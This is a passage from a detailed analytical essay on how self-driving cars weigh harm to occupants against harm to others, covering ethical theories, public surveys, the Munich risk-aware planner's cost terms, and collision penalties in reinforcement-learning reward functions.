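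It is unclear how much less weight a car should give to harm to people who caused the danger. If that harm counted for nothing, the car could kill a pedestrian who crossed on red to save its passenger from a bruise, which is far too harsh. Ignoring responsibility also has odd results. The Ethics Centre describes a driver who plays "chicken" by driving on the wrong side of the road straight at an automated car, and asks whether the automated car should endanger its own passengers to avoid the crash.

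A discount also requires the car to identify who is responsible. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, points out that software would have difficulty distinguishing someone who stepped into the road from someone blown there by a gust of wind. Even when the cause is obvious, some of the people at risk may not be responsible. If a motorcyclist with a passenger runs a red light, discounting both their lives penalises the passenger, who did not choose to run it.

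Kauppinen accepts that cars cannot yet make these judgements and sees this as a reason to keep human drivers in control where pedestrians are common, even if that means more accidents overall. That is impossible in a taxi with nobody on board who can drive. A rule that gives less weight to the safety of anyone crossing against a signal would be easy to program, but it would apply to a lost child as well as to a reckless adult.

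### Priority for the worst-off

The philosopher Derek Leben applies John Rawls's theory of justice to crashes. Rawls asked what rules people would choose if they did not know who they would turn out to be, and argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible. Under Leben's proposal, a self-driving car calculates each person's chance of survival on every available path, finds the lowest chance on each path, and takes the path where that chance is highest.

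If the rule uses serious injury instead of death, it gives a clear answer in the hard case. The worst-off person faces a 30 percent risk if the car brakes and a 20 percent risk if it swerves, so the car should swerve. The answer is the same with two passengers on board, each facing a 20 percent risk from the swerve, although swerving would then cause more total expected harm than braking.

This indifference to numbers is hard to accept in extreme cases. Suppose one path leaves one person with a 10 percent chance of survival and nineteen others unharmed, while another leaves all twenty with an 11 percent chance. The rule selects the second path, where the expected number of deaths is nearly eighteen instead of about one. A defender could say that the car should count numbers when the worst risks are nearly equal, but that would give up part of what made Leben's rule distinctive. Keeling (2019),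 in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, also raises the practical problem that the car may not know how many people a collision would involve.

### Letting traffic law decide

The last position relies on the responsibilities traffic law already gives each road user, rather than on weights. Other people count on road users to meet these responsibilities. A car meets this standard if it keeps to a safe speed, stays in its lane and brakes for anyone in its path. It may swerve if the way is clear, but not if that would endanger someone else. The Stanford engineer J. Christian Gerdes has similarly argued that the duty of care drivers already owe other people settles most supposed dilemmas. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* argues from vehicle dynamics that the best response in such cases is always an emergency stop.

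Lawlor gives the most detailed moral defence of staying in lane, arguing that pavements, pedestrian crossings and traffic islands are "safe spaces", which a car may not enter if doing so would put anyone at risk. People are in a safe space whenever they are somewhere they are allowed to be. This includes the occupants of a law-abiding automated car, so in the hard case the car should brake and not swerve.

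Two of Lawlor's examples show that no single harm weight can reproduce Lawlor's rule. In the first, five pedestrians run across a mountain road. The car can stay in its lane and kill them, swerve onto the pavement and kill one other pedestrian, or drive off a cliff and kill its only passenger. Lawlor's rule has the car stay in its lane. A planner would choose that over the cliff only at a harm weight below 0.2, but at any such weight above zero it would swerve onto the pavement instead. In the second, a truck appears in front of a car with five passengers. Staying in lane gives each passenger a 36 percent chance of dying, while swerving gives a pedestrian on the pavement a 1 percent chance. Lawlor's rule again has the car stay in its lane, which a planner would do only at a weight above 180.

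Lawlor defends the second result by comparing it to surgery. A surgeon may not perform a procedure on a healthy patient without consent if it has a 1 percent chance of killing that patient, even to save five other people. The comparison is imperfect because the patient came in only for a check-up, whereas everyone who uses a street accepts some risk from traffic. Lawlor also allows a car to impose a "negligible" risk but doesn't say how small a risk must be to qualify.

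The table shows how the six positions apply when the details of the hard case change. For illustration, it uses weights of 0.5 for occupant priority and the reckless pedestrian's discount, and 2 for outsider priority.

| Position | Reckless pedestrian, one passenger | Reckless pedestrian, two passengers | Wind blew the pedestrian into the road, one passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | Swerve | Brake | Swerve |
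| Occupant priority | Brake | Brake | Brake |
| Outsider priority | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve |
| Discount for creating danger | Brake | Brake | Swerve |
| Priority for the worst-off | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve |
| Traffic law and safe spaces | Brake | Brake | Brake |

### The dispute over trolley cases

Much of this debate uses *trolley cases*, named after a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the version for automated cars, the car has two options with known outcomes, and both harm somebody. In Himmelreich's (2018) opening example, a person appears in front of a car at the mouth of a tunnel, and the car can either kill that person or hit the wall and kill its passenger.

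Nyholm and Smids, in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, identify three differences between trolley cases and programming real cars. Many people design a car's software in advance, with many situations in mind, whereas the person in a trolley case makes one decision on the spot. Real crashes also raise questions of moral and legal responsibility that trolley cases leave out. Finally, the outcomes in a trolley case are certain, while a car's software can only estimate how likely each outcome is.

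Himmelreich doubts that a car would ever face a trolley-style choice between victims. A car going slowly enough to choose can probably avoid hitting anyone, and one going too fast to stop probably lacks the control to choose. Neural networks also learn to drive from data instead of following rules that a philosopher could write down. The engineer Noah Goodall proposed moving from trolley problems to risk management, which means deciding how much risk to accept and who bears it.

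Keeling's reply compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which describes gases that don't exist but helps to explain real ones. If swerving into one person to save five seems wrong in an idealised case, then total harm is not the only thing that matters, and that lesson carries over to real roads. Risk doesn't change this. In standard decision theory, a car choosing among actions *a* picks the one with the highest value of

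Σ cr(ω_i) · u(x_i),

where cr(ω_i) is how likely the car thinks it is that the world is in state ω_i, and u(x_i) is the moral value of the outcome of *a* in that state. Trolley cases help to determine u, which a planner needs however uncertain it is about the world.

But Keeling agrees with Himmelreich that trolley cases make poor instructions for software, and gives them the more modest role of helping designers work out what matters. Lawlor adds that the method works by comparing cases that differ. The original trolley problem asked why it seems permissible to divert the trolley but not to cut up one patient to save five, so the differences between cars and trolleys are a starting point for the analysis.

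### Small choices over many trips

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan describe a statistical version of the trolley problem in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*. Nobody can predict which pedestrian a bull bar will kill, but bull bars change how many pedestrians die across a country's roads, and that was reason enough to regulate them. The way automated cars drive can similarly shift deaths between groups.

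Suppose a fleet overtakes cyclists a billion times a year. With its usual lane position, it kills 20 cyclists and 5 occupants. If every car moves 20 cm towards the centre line, it kills 12 cyclists and 9 occupants. No single trip involves a dilemma, and an engineer watching a thousand hours of video would probably see nothing wrong with either setting. Yet the change saves eight cyclists and kills four more occupants, so its break-even weight is 0.5, meaning the two settings are equally harmful if a cyclist's death counts half as much as an occupant's.

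Himmelreich's objection doesn't apply to this version, because the car has full control when it chooses where to drive in its lane. Traffic law gives little guidance here, since both lane positions are legal, and Lawlor's ban on non-negligible risks doesn't apply when each overtaking manoeuvre carries a risk of a few in a billion. Most of the cyclists have done nothing reckless that could justify giving their safety less weight. The remaining disagreement is over whether cyclists should count for less than occupants, the same, or more. Kauppinen's argument that passengers choose the risk and benefit from it applies fully here, as does the manufacturer's duty to its customers.

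### What people say they want

In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan reported six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States. In the first, 76 percent of 182 respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Support depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved. In a second survey, of 451 people, only 23 percent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one.

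In a survey of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 out of 100 without government regulation, but 21 if the government required cars to minimise casualties. The researchers warned that such a requirement could delay adoption and so cause more deaths than it prevented. This is the most serious practical argument for favouring occupants, but it still counts everyone's death equally. It also depends on what people said they would buy, years before most of them could buy or ride in an automated car.

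The Moral Machine, an online survey by the same research group, collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Respondents looked at drawings of two possible crashes and chose which one should happen. They slightly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers. Of the nine preferences measured, only the preference for not intervening was weaker. The preference for sparing people who were crossing legally was considerably stronger, and its strength varied between countries. The respondents were volunteers, so even a sample this large doesn't represent the world's population.

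Studies that use risks instead of certain deaths give different results. In two experiments with 1,638 people, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019, *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*) found that participants tended to accept staying in lane and braking hard as a reasonable default, even when it did not minimise expected harm. Krügel and Uhl (2024, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*) asked a representative sample of Germans to position cars in everyday traffic and found that they were willing to take on some risk themselves to protect other road users. The gap between what people want from their own cars and from other people's may therefore be smaller for lane positions than for hypothetical sacrifices.

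The Moral Machine researchers argue that ethical principles for cars are useless if the public rejects them and refuses to use the cars. Nyholm reports John Harris's reply that a society should settle matters of life and death through careful moral and legal deliberation, not gut reactions to cartoons. Keeling holds that a good rule needs broad public acceptance, but that acceptance isn't enough because a majority can favour something immoral.

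Surveys are good evidence about whether people will use a car, and they could reasonably help choose between weights that are all morally defensible. But they can't show that a weight is fair to the people who bear the risk. If most people in a town travel by car and prefer a weight of 0.5, they may prefer it simply because they expect to be inside the car. A cyclist could understand the survey and still object that motorists shouldn't protect themselves in ways that injure more people outside the car, and the size of the majority doesn't show whether that objection is right.

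## Planners that contain explicit harm weights

A car can apply an agreed harm weight only if its planner has a parameter for it. Several research planners do, and most of the recent work on them builds on the one by Geisslinger and colleagues. Its cost function adds together terms for several philosophical positions, each with its own adjustable weight, so anyone who reads the code can see how much each position counts.

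### From candidate paths to a choice

The planner generates candidate paths, each about two seconds long, and calculates the risk each one poses to every road user. It then sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path in the top level is one the car can physically drive, with no predicted crash and no risk above a set limit, the *maximum acceptable risk*. The planner calculates a cost for each path in the highest level that contains any, and the car follows the one with the lowest cost. This cycle repeats ten times a second.

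The planner rejects any path above the limit, however much time it would save, as long as an acceptable path remains. If none remains, the planner ignores comfort and progress and minimises risk alone.

*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024), a doctoral dissertation that extends the work, shows the limit's effect in a simulation where a car is behind a slow scooter on a country road with a stream of oncoming trucks. Without a limit, the car pulled out to overtake because the penalty for delay grew as it fell further below its target speed. With the limit set at 10⁻⁷ and everything else unchanged, it stayed behind the scooter. The limit works only if the planner looks far enough ahead. When the horizon was one second instead of two, the planner could not properly assess the risk of overtaking before the car was committed.

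### Four terms for risk

Among acceptable paths, the risk part of the cost is

J_Risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − (w_B / *n*)·J_R,

where *n* is the number of risks under comparison and each *w* is a weight that the developer chooses. The four terms are:

- **Total risk**, J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / *n*. This is the average risk, and minimising it is the equal-weight position.
- **Inequality**, J_E, the average difference between two road users' risks, taken over all pairs.
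- **Worst possible harm**, J_M = (largest H)^γ, where H is the injury a collision would cause on a scale from 0 to 1. This term ignores how likely the collision is. The exponent γ shrinks the result to about the size of the other terms.
- **Responsibility**, J_R = r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ, where r runs from 0 for someone who bears no responsibility for the danger to just under 1 for someone who bears nearly all of it.

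Because the last term is subtracted, the planner gives less weight to the risk to people who caused the danger. The 2022 preprint misprints this term as J_B, which would cancel the first term, but the surrounding text describes J_R.

The preprint also omits the division by *n*, which matters more than the misprint. Without the division, a person's risk enters the first and last terms with a factor of w_B·(1/*n* − r), which turns negative once r exceeds 1/*n*. With two road users and an r of 0.6, the car would have a reason to endanger the person at fault, which the term was supposed to rule out. Geisslinger's dissertation adds the division, so the factor becomes w_B·(1 − r)/*n*, which is always positive.

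To set r, the planner works out the area each road user could reach without breaking traffic law. If a collision would happen outside that area, the planner assigns responsibility to that road user. Motor vehicles also get a small r based on their mass, whatever they do, because they bring more danger to the road than pedestrians or cyclists. A driver about to hit the car from behind also gets a small r. Geisslinger leaves the actual values to future research and points out that the car can misjudge, since a driver who seems to break a rule may be avoiding something beyond the range of the car's sensors.

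The discount for people who create danger applies only to the total-risk term. A cyclist who runs a red light still counts in full in the inequality and worst-harm terms, so the planner reduces the cyclist's protection less than it would if the discount applied to every term.

### Two paths, different weights

Take the car, the cyclist and the oncoming truck again, with new numbers. The truck driver's own risk is small enough to leave out.

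| | Path A: close to the cyclist | Path B: towards the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 0.8% × 0.50 = 0.0040 | 0.5% × 0.50 = 0.0025 |
| Occupant's risk | 0.25% × 0.40 = 0.0010 | 0.5% × 0.55 = 0.00275 |
| Total risk, J_B | 0.00250 | 0.00263 |
| Inequality, J_E | 0.00300 | 0.00025 |
| Worst harm, J_M, with γ = 10 | 0.00098 | 0.00253 |

Path A has slightly less total risk and a milder worst case. Path B divides the risk almost evenly. The choice therefore depends on the weights:

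| Weights (total / inequality / worst harm) | Cost of A | Cost of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.00250 | 0.00263 | A |
| 0 / 1 / 0 | 0.00300 | 0.00025 | B |
| 0 / 0 / 1 | 0.00098 | 0.00253 | A |
| ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ | 0.00216 | 0.00180 | B |
| 0.53 / 0.12 / 0.35 | 0.00203 | 0.00231 | A |

The last row uses average weights from a survey that Geisslinger ran. Lowering the exponent γ from 10 to 8 raises the worst-harm terms to 0.0039 and 0.0084, and the planner with equal weights switches to path A. In practice, γ therefore acts as another weight, although Geisslinger treats it as a scaling factor.

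### The harm weight hidden in the formula

None of the terms distinguishes between people inside and outside the car. Total risk on its own therefore gives a harm weight of 1. The inequality term changes that, because it raises the cost when the highest risk goes up and lowers the cost when the lowest risk goes up. After adding the two terms together, the highest risk has a factor of (w_B + 2w_E)/*n* and the lowest has (w_B − 2w_E)/*n*. If the cyclist has the highest risk and the occupant the lowest, the harm weight is

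*w* = (w_B + 2w_E) / (w_B − 2w_E).

With the survey's weights, a cyclist's harm counts 0.77 / 0.29, or about 2.7, times as much as the occupant's when the cyclist is in greater danger. When the occupant is in greater danger, it counts only 0.38 times as much. Geisslinger considers the EU's rule on people outside the vehicle satisfied because the formula treats everyone alike. If the rule is read strictly as setting a minimum weight of 1, cases like the second could still break it.

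When the weights are equal, w_B − 2w_E is negative, so the cost falls when the safest person's risk rises, even if nobody else becomes safer. Suppose the occupant's risk on path A doubled to 0.0020 while the cyclist's stayed at 0.0040. Average risk would rise by 0.0005 and inequality would fall by 0.0010, so the planner would assign the path a lower cost, although it is worse for the occupant and no better for the cyclist. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. It can happen whenever w_E is more than half of w_B.

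The formula also omits the number of people in a vehicle, which the planner usually can't know. A car carrying four people counts as one road user, so each person gets a quarter of the weight of someone driving alone.

### The simulated tests

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public library of recorded and hand-made traffic situations from several countries. They weighted total risk, inequality and worst harm equally and compared the planner with two others. The "selfish" planner minimised only the risk to its own car, and the "standard" planner had no risk terms.

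Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison used the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone. The car's own risk was similar under the equal-weight and selfish planners, but the equal-weight planner put third parties, especially vulnerable road users, at much lower risk. In the simulated crashes, however, harm to third parties as a whole was similar under both planners. The researchers attributed this to errors in the risk estimates and the small number of crashes.

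The simulations did not test the responsibility term. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so only the car could avoid a collision, and there was no sensible way to assign responsibility to anyone else.

Geisslinger's dissertation repeats the test with the survey's weights and also runs each term by itself. The table gives the total harm from all simulated crashes, on a scale where the worst injury to one road user counts as 1.

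| Planner | The car itself | Vulnerable road users | Other third parties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk terms | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Inequality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

Switching from the selfish planner to the survey weights raised harm inside the car by 0.51 and cut harm outside it by 0.84. This is an improvement if harm to outsiders is given more than 0.61 times the weight of harm to occupants, so it is an improvement for anyone who weights them equally. Among people outside the car, only vulnerable road users benefited. Harm to them fell by more than half, while harm to other third parties, mostly people in other vehicles, rose by a third. The effect on the car also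 looks larger when measured by average risk, which rose by about half, though from a very low level.

Minimising total risk alone protected vulnerable road users almost as well as the survey weights did, and protected everyone else better. So nearly all of the protection came from counting people outside the car equally with those inside. The other two terms contributed little at these weights and did badly on their own. Compared with minimising total risk, minimising inequality added 5.42 to the harm in the car and reduced harm to third parties by only 0.08, which is roughly what one would expect if it equalises risk mainly by making the safer people worse off.

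These numbers are small enough that a total of 1.50 could come from two or three crashes, and the gap of 0.08 between two planners could easily be chance. Many of the scenarios are also deliberately hard. The winning planners in CommonRoad's 2023 competition solved between 36 and 50 percent of them, so the crash rates don't directly show how often the planners would crash on real roads.

The maximum acceptable risk affected total harm more than the weights did. Adding a limit of 10⁻⁵ to the planner with survey weights cut total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, about ten times the difference between that planner and the selfish one. A stricter limit of 10⁻⁶ raised it to 12.73, which Geisslinger attributes to the fixed paths of the other vehicles, since a car that slows or stops can cause a crash if nobody else brakes. The limit barely changed how the harm was divided between groups.

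The dissertation tests the planner only in simulation. On one core of a laptop, the risk and responsibility calculations more than doubled the planning time per path, although splitting the work between processors would shorten it.

### Who should set the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues do not recommend particular weights or a risk limit. They think these should come from a social consensus among road users and might differ between countries. The survey was a first attempt to find that consensus. Participants answered nine questions, each with two options that exposed two people to different chances and severities of injury. They did not know which person they would be, an idea taken from Rawls. Each answer ruled out some combinations of weights, and all nine together left a small range of possible weights.

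Geisslinger excluded people who had answered in under two seconds, which left 247 participants. Their average weights were 53 percent for total risk, 35 percent for worst harm and 12 percent for inequality. For 81 percent of participants, some combination of the three terms could reproduce all nine of their answers, compared with about 7 percent if the answers were random. This is decent evidence that the terms capture how these people think about risk.

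The survey is much weaker evidence about what the weights should be. Most participants were German, and four-fifths were men. They also disagreed widely, especially when reducing total risk conflicted with limiting the worst harm. Geisslinger concedes that an average of such different views is a compromise, and suggests that later surveys ask people which settings they could accept instead of which they prefer.

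### The critique

Geisslinger and colleagues published the final version of the planner in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2023. Later that year, the same journal published a critique by Kirchmair and Paulo, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo argue that some of the planner's ethical principles are taken out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

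There seems to be no published reply, but Geisslinger's dissertation, submitted a few months after the critique, accepts that the principles conflict and uses the conflicts as an argument for combining them. Each principle gives a bad answer somewhere:

- Minimising total risk would give one person a 50 percent chance of the worst possible harm, to avoid giving two people a 50 percent chance of a harm of 0.6.
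- Minimising inequality would choose certain, maximal harm to two people over a 10 percent chance of slight harm to one of them.
- Minimising the worst harm would choose certain injuries of 0.6 and 0.5 over a 50 percent chance of maximal harm to each person.

In most of the 2,000 scenarios, all three principles led to similar paths. In some, the paths were more than 10 metres apart after two seconds.

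A weighted sum of harms always produces an answer, but that doesn't make the answer a justified compromise. Someone who thinks a car may never sacrifice one person to lower total harm will reject a formula that allows it whenever the reduction in harm is large enough. Geisslinger answers this sort of worry with the engineering argument that the planner only has to improve on existing software. The comparison with the selfish planner supports that argument for vulnerable road users.

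The criticism that the planner takes principles out of context applies most strongly to the worst-harm term. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society and people's prospects over a lifetime. The planner applies his idea to a single manoeuvre and, unlike Leben's version for cars, ignores probability. It also predicts where people will go using bell-shaped curves that never reach zero, so an extremely unlikely collision could still determine the path. When the planner used only this risk term, it caused nearly as much harm as when it used none.

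Paulo and Kirchmair have since written a book arguing that the public has to decide whom self-driving cars should save. In *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) reviews the book from a technical perspective and calls this "a hard pill to swallow". If cars always just braked in an emergency, the weights would matter mainly in ordinary choices such as lane position.

### Risk from each road user's viewpoint

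The Munich planner estimates the chance of a collision from the car's data about other road users. In February 2026 Tolksdorf and colleagues added an estimate of what those road users know about the car. Suppose an automated car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and then cuts in. The manoeuvre looks safe in the automated car's data because its sensors detect the other vehicle well, but the other driver hasn't seen it coming and faces more risk.

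Their planner therefore calculates two risks for each possible collision between the automated car and another road user, one from each side. It does not estimate the risk of collisions among the other road users. The researchers criticise the Munich planner for ignoring such differences. This criticism is too harsh on injuries, because the Munich planner's harm formula already gives a cyclist and a car different values. However, that planner does leave out how well other people can predict the car.

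The comparison used the three cost functions described earlier: "egoistic" (only the car's risk), "altruistic" (only other people's) and "collective" (the average of the two). It covered 683 CommonRoad scenarios, of which 547 were at a T-junction, 71 involved merging and 65 came from recorded American highway traffic. Each scenario ran once with the egoistic function and three times with each of the other two, varying how uncertain other road users were about what the car would do.

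Compared with the egoistic function, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. Combined risk was equal or lower under the collective function in every setting, as expected, since that function minimises combined risk. The trade therefore at least broke even at a weight of 1. The percentages alone don't give the exact break-even weight, which also depends on the initial size of each risk.

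The altruistic function, which ignored the car's own risk, produced the highest combined risk of the three. It put the car in much more danger without consistently making others safer than the collective function did. Extreme weights in favour of outsiders may therefore greatly increase the risk to occupants while giving outsiders little extra protection.

The other vehicles in these simulations did not react to the car either, which may have made altruism look worse than it is. At the T-junction, when others were most uncertain about the altruistic car, it covered 46 metres on average, against 52 for the egoistic car, and ended up closer to the nearest vehicle, at 3.6 metres instead of 4.1. A human driver would probably slow down or steer around a car that hesitated.

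When merging, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap if the other drivers could easily predict its movements, and waited for a larger gap if they couldn't. But the researchers had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because there are hardly any good models of it. They also reported estimated risks rather than crashes, and measured severity by impact energy, which is a poor predictor of how badly a collision hurts a pedestrian. The scenarios mainly involve encounters between vehicles, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to pedestrians or cyclists.

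### Constraints and blame

A planner can accept any cost if a large enough benefit elsewhere in the sum outweighs it, but it discards every path that breaks a *constraint*. Sarah Thornton, J. Christian Gerdes and two colleagues at Stanford used this difference in 2017 to translate moral theories into control software. They treated duties that should hold regardless of consequences as constraints, and goals that the car should balance against others as costs.

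A constraint can also be described as a harm weight. If the car must leave a cyclist at least 1.5 metres, the constraint gives the cyclist's safety infinite weight below that distance and no weight beyond it. The designer also needs a rule for when no path satisfies the constraint, and that rule usually uses harm weights. The Munich planner has such a rule for when no path meets its risk limit.

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) describes a design between the two. The planner normally assigns such a high penalty to areas that traffic rules forbid that it treats them like obstacles. A separate supervisor checks the planned path against the reasons of the people affected. If the path fits those reasons poorly, the planner can temporarily lower the penalty and search again. For instance, a car stuck behind a cyclist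 at a solid centre line might then cross the line to pass with more room. When the penalty is lowered, and by how much, would affect how much risk the cyclist, the car's occupants and oncoming drivers each face.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* has no harm weight. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed it in 2017 as a set of formulas for the distances a car must keep. A car that keeps them, and responds properly when somebody else breaks them, should never be to blame for a crash. The minimum distance behind another vehicle is

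d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and ρ is the rear vehicle's response time. The formula is for the worst case, in which the rear vehicle accelerates at *a* until it responds and then brakes at only b_min, while the front vehicle brakes at b_max. If both travel at 50 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the distance is about 25 metres.

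The formula does not include injury, so a car needs the same gap behind a motorcyclist as behind a truck that can brake equally hard. Like letting traffic law decide, this avoids comparing lives. But if two lane positions both respect the required distances, the car may take either, so a planner that favors the car's own occupants could still follow the rules. Geisslinger adds that such approaches tend to neglect the risk that remains when other people behave unpredictably, and cites early findings that a car relying on them alone could prioritize avoiding blame over preventing accidents.

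### A patent and a training method

Google's patent *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2014) describes software that evaluates whether a car should move to see better, for example by changing lanes for a clearer view of a traffic light. For each bad event the move could cause, such as a collision, the software multiplies a "risk magnitude" by the event's probability. It subtracts the sum of these products from the value of the information the move is expected to provide, and can recommend the move if the result is above a threshold.

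If a planner assigned one magnitude to injuring a passenger and another to injuring a pedestrian equally badly, the pedestrian magnitude divided by the passenger magnitude would be an explicit harm weight. Some accounts of the patent describe a table of numerical penalties for different collisions. The patent's claims, which define what it legally protects, include the multiplication but no numbers, so a table elsewhere in the document would be an illustration, not a requirement. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, received a later patent with the same title and inventors, Teller and Lombrozo (2022). Neither patent is evidence that Waymo's cars use the method, or of what magnitudes they would use if they did.

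Explicit weights can also guide a system that learns to drive. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the Munich terms for total risk, inequality and worst harm as costs during training, and includes a "selfish" mode for comparison. The method treats all road users equally, though a developer could extend the terms to favour vulnerable ones. The weights influence what the system learns, but the finished driving policy need not contain them as separate numbers.

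## Reward functions and benchmark scores in reinforcement learning

Driving systems that learn by trial and error, a method called *reinforcement learning*, take their trade-offs from the reward function. The *return* for a whole trip is the sum of the rewards at each step:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T.

Training searches for the policy with the highest average return. Without an explicit rule, the policy learns to leave a cyclist more room if doing so avoids more in collision penalties than it loses in reward for progress. The harm weight therefore depends on how the penalties for different collisions compare with the injuries those collisions cause, even if the engineer who chose the penalties only wanted the car to get moving without hitting things.

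### What a flat penalty implies

The simplest safety term subtracts the same number of points for every collision. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, cite a dozen papers that use it, but object that it treats a minor bump like a high-speed collision with a pedestrian.

It also sets a harm weight. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h might hit either a pedestrian or a solid wall. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, the pedestrian has about a 50 percent risk of a serious injury. Hitting the wall changes the car's speed by about 50 km/h, as a head-on crash with an identical car at the same speed would. For that crash, the figures from Campolettano and colleagues at Waymo put an occupant's risk at about 10 percent. The weight is the penalty per unit of harm in one collision divided by the penalty per unit of harm in the other:

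*w* = (pedestrian penalty / 0.50) / (wall penalty / 0.10).

If the two penalties are equal, *w* is 0.2, so a unit of harm to the pedestrian counts a fifth as much as the same harm to the occupant. The value of *w* depends on the injury data. In Lubbe and colleagues' sample of belted people in modern cars, the occupant's risk reached 10 percent only at 75 km/h, where the pedestrian's risk is about 90 percent. Those figures give a *w* of 0.11.

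Suppose one path carries a 1 percent chance of hitting the pedestrian and another a 1.5 percent chance of hitting the wall. With a flat penalty of 100 points, the first path loses 1 point on average and the second loses 1.5, so training favours the path that endangers the pedestrian, even though its expected harm is higher (0.0050, against 0.0015 for the other path).

### Penalties that depend on speed or on who is hit

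Cai and Hsu (2021), in *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving*, used a penalty that grows with the square of the car's speed *v*, in metres per second:

1,000 × (*v*² + 0.5).

Cai and Hsu's formula penalizes a collision at their car's top speed of 6 m/s (22 km/h) by 36,500 points, as much as standing still for 9,125 time steps. Its main advantage over a flat penalty is that braking still reduces the penalty when the car can no longer avoid a collision. Braking from 50 to 24 km/h before hitting a pedestrian cuts the penalty by a factor of 4.3 and the risk of serious injury by a factor of 5.

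But the formula is the same for any road user or obstacle, so hitting a pedestrian still brings the same penalty as hitting a wall at the same speed. It also uses only the car's own speed, so a car that creeps into the path of a fast motorcycle gets a very small penalty.

A designer can instead set penalties by type of road user. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2018 system called CIRL that subtracts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian or vehicle and 50 for hitting anything else, such as a tree. The table compares these rules with a penalty proportional to the risk of serious injury. Its last two columns give the pedestrian's harm weight relative to that of an occupant whose car hits the wall.

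| Penalty rule | Pedestrian at 24 km/h | Pedestrian at 50 km/h | Wall at 50 km/h | Weight, pedestrian at 24 km/h | Weight, pedestrian at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Speed squared | 44,900 | 193,400 | 193,400 | 0.23 | 0.2 |
| By road user | 100 | 100 | 50 | 2 | 0.4 |
| By injury risk | 10 | 50 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last rule gives a constant weight. The speed-squared penalty does worse than the flat one in the first comparison. A pedestrian hit at 24 km/h and an occupant whose car hits a wall at 50 km/h both have about a 10 percent risk of serious injury, but the speed-squared penalty is more than four times as large for the wall crash.

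These weights leave out the reward that a car forfeits when a collision ends its trip. In CIRL, the car receives points equal to its speed in km/h ten times a second, so a collision halfway through a 1 km trip at 60 km/h forfeits 18,000 points. The difference between 50 and 100 points is very small compared with that loss, so the weight falls back to about 0.2.

Other terms in the reward can matter as much as the collision penalty. CIRL also subtracts 100 points for each step in the oncoming lane, or 1,000 for a full second. Suppose a car halfway through its trip could cross the centre line for a second to give a cyclist more room. If later rewards count in full, crossing raises the expected reward only if it lowers the chance of a collision by more than about 5.5 percentage points. The lane penalty therefore discourages the car from giving the cyclist more room when the reduction in risk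 is smaller than that.

Some rewards also penalise near misses, often through *time to collision*, the time until two road users would meet if neither changed speed or direction. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added two such terms, with a coefficient of 200 for traffic ahead and 50 for traffic to the side. Both terms measure the time to collision only with surrounding vehicles, so neither penalises a near miss with a pedestrian. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a near-miss term with a collision penalty that varies with severity and type of road user.

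A penalty based on injury needs an injury model inside the simulator. Some researchers have used damage to the car instead, but Abouelazm and colleagues consider such damage extremely difficult to calculate outside a simulation. It would also be a poor measure of harm, since hitting a pedestrian does little damage to the car. Li and Okhrin's harm-based penalty and the training method built on the Munich planner's risk terms both come closer to the last row of the table.

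### Hard limits on risk

A developer can also set a limit on risk, as in the Munich planner. During training, the usual method is to maximise

return − λ × (collision cost − limit).

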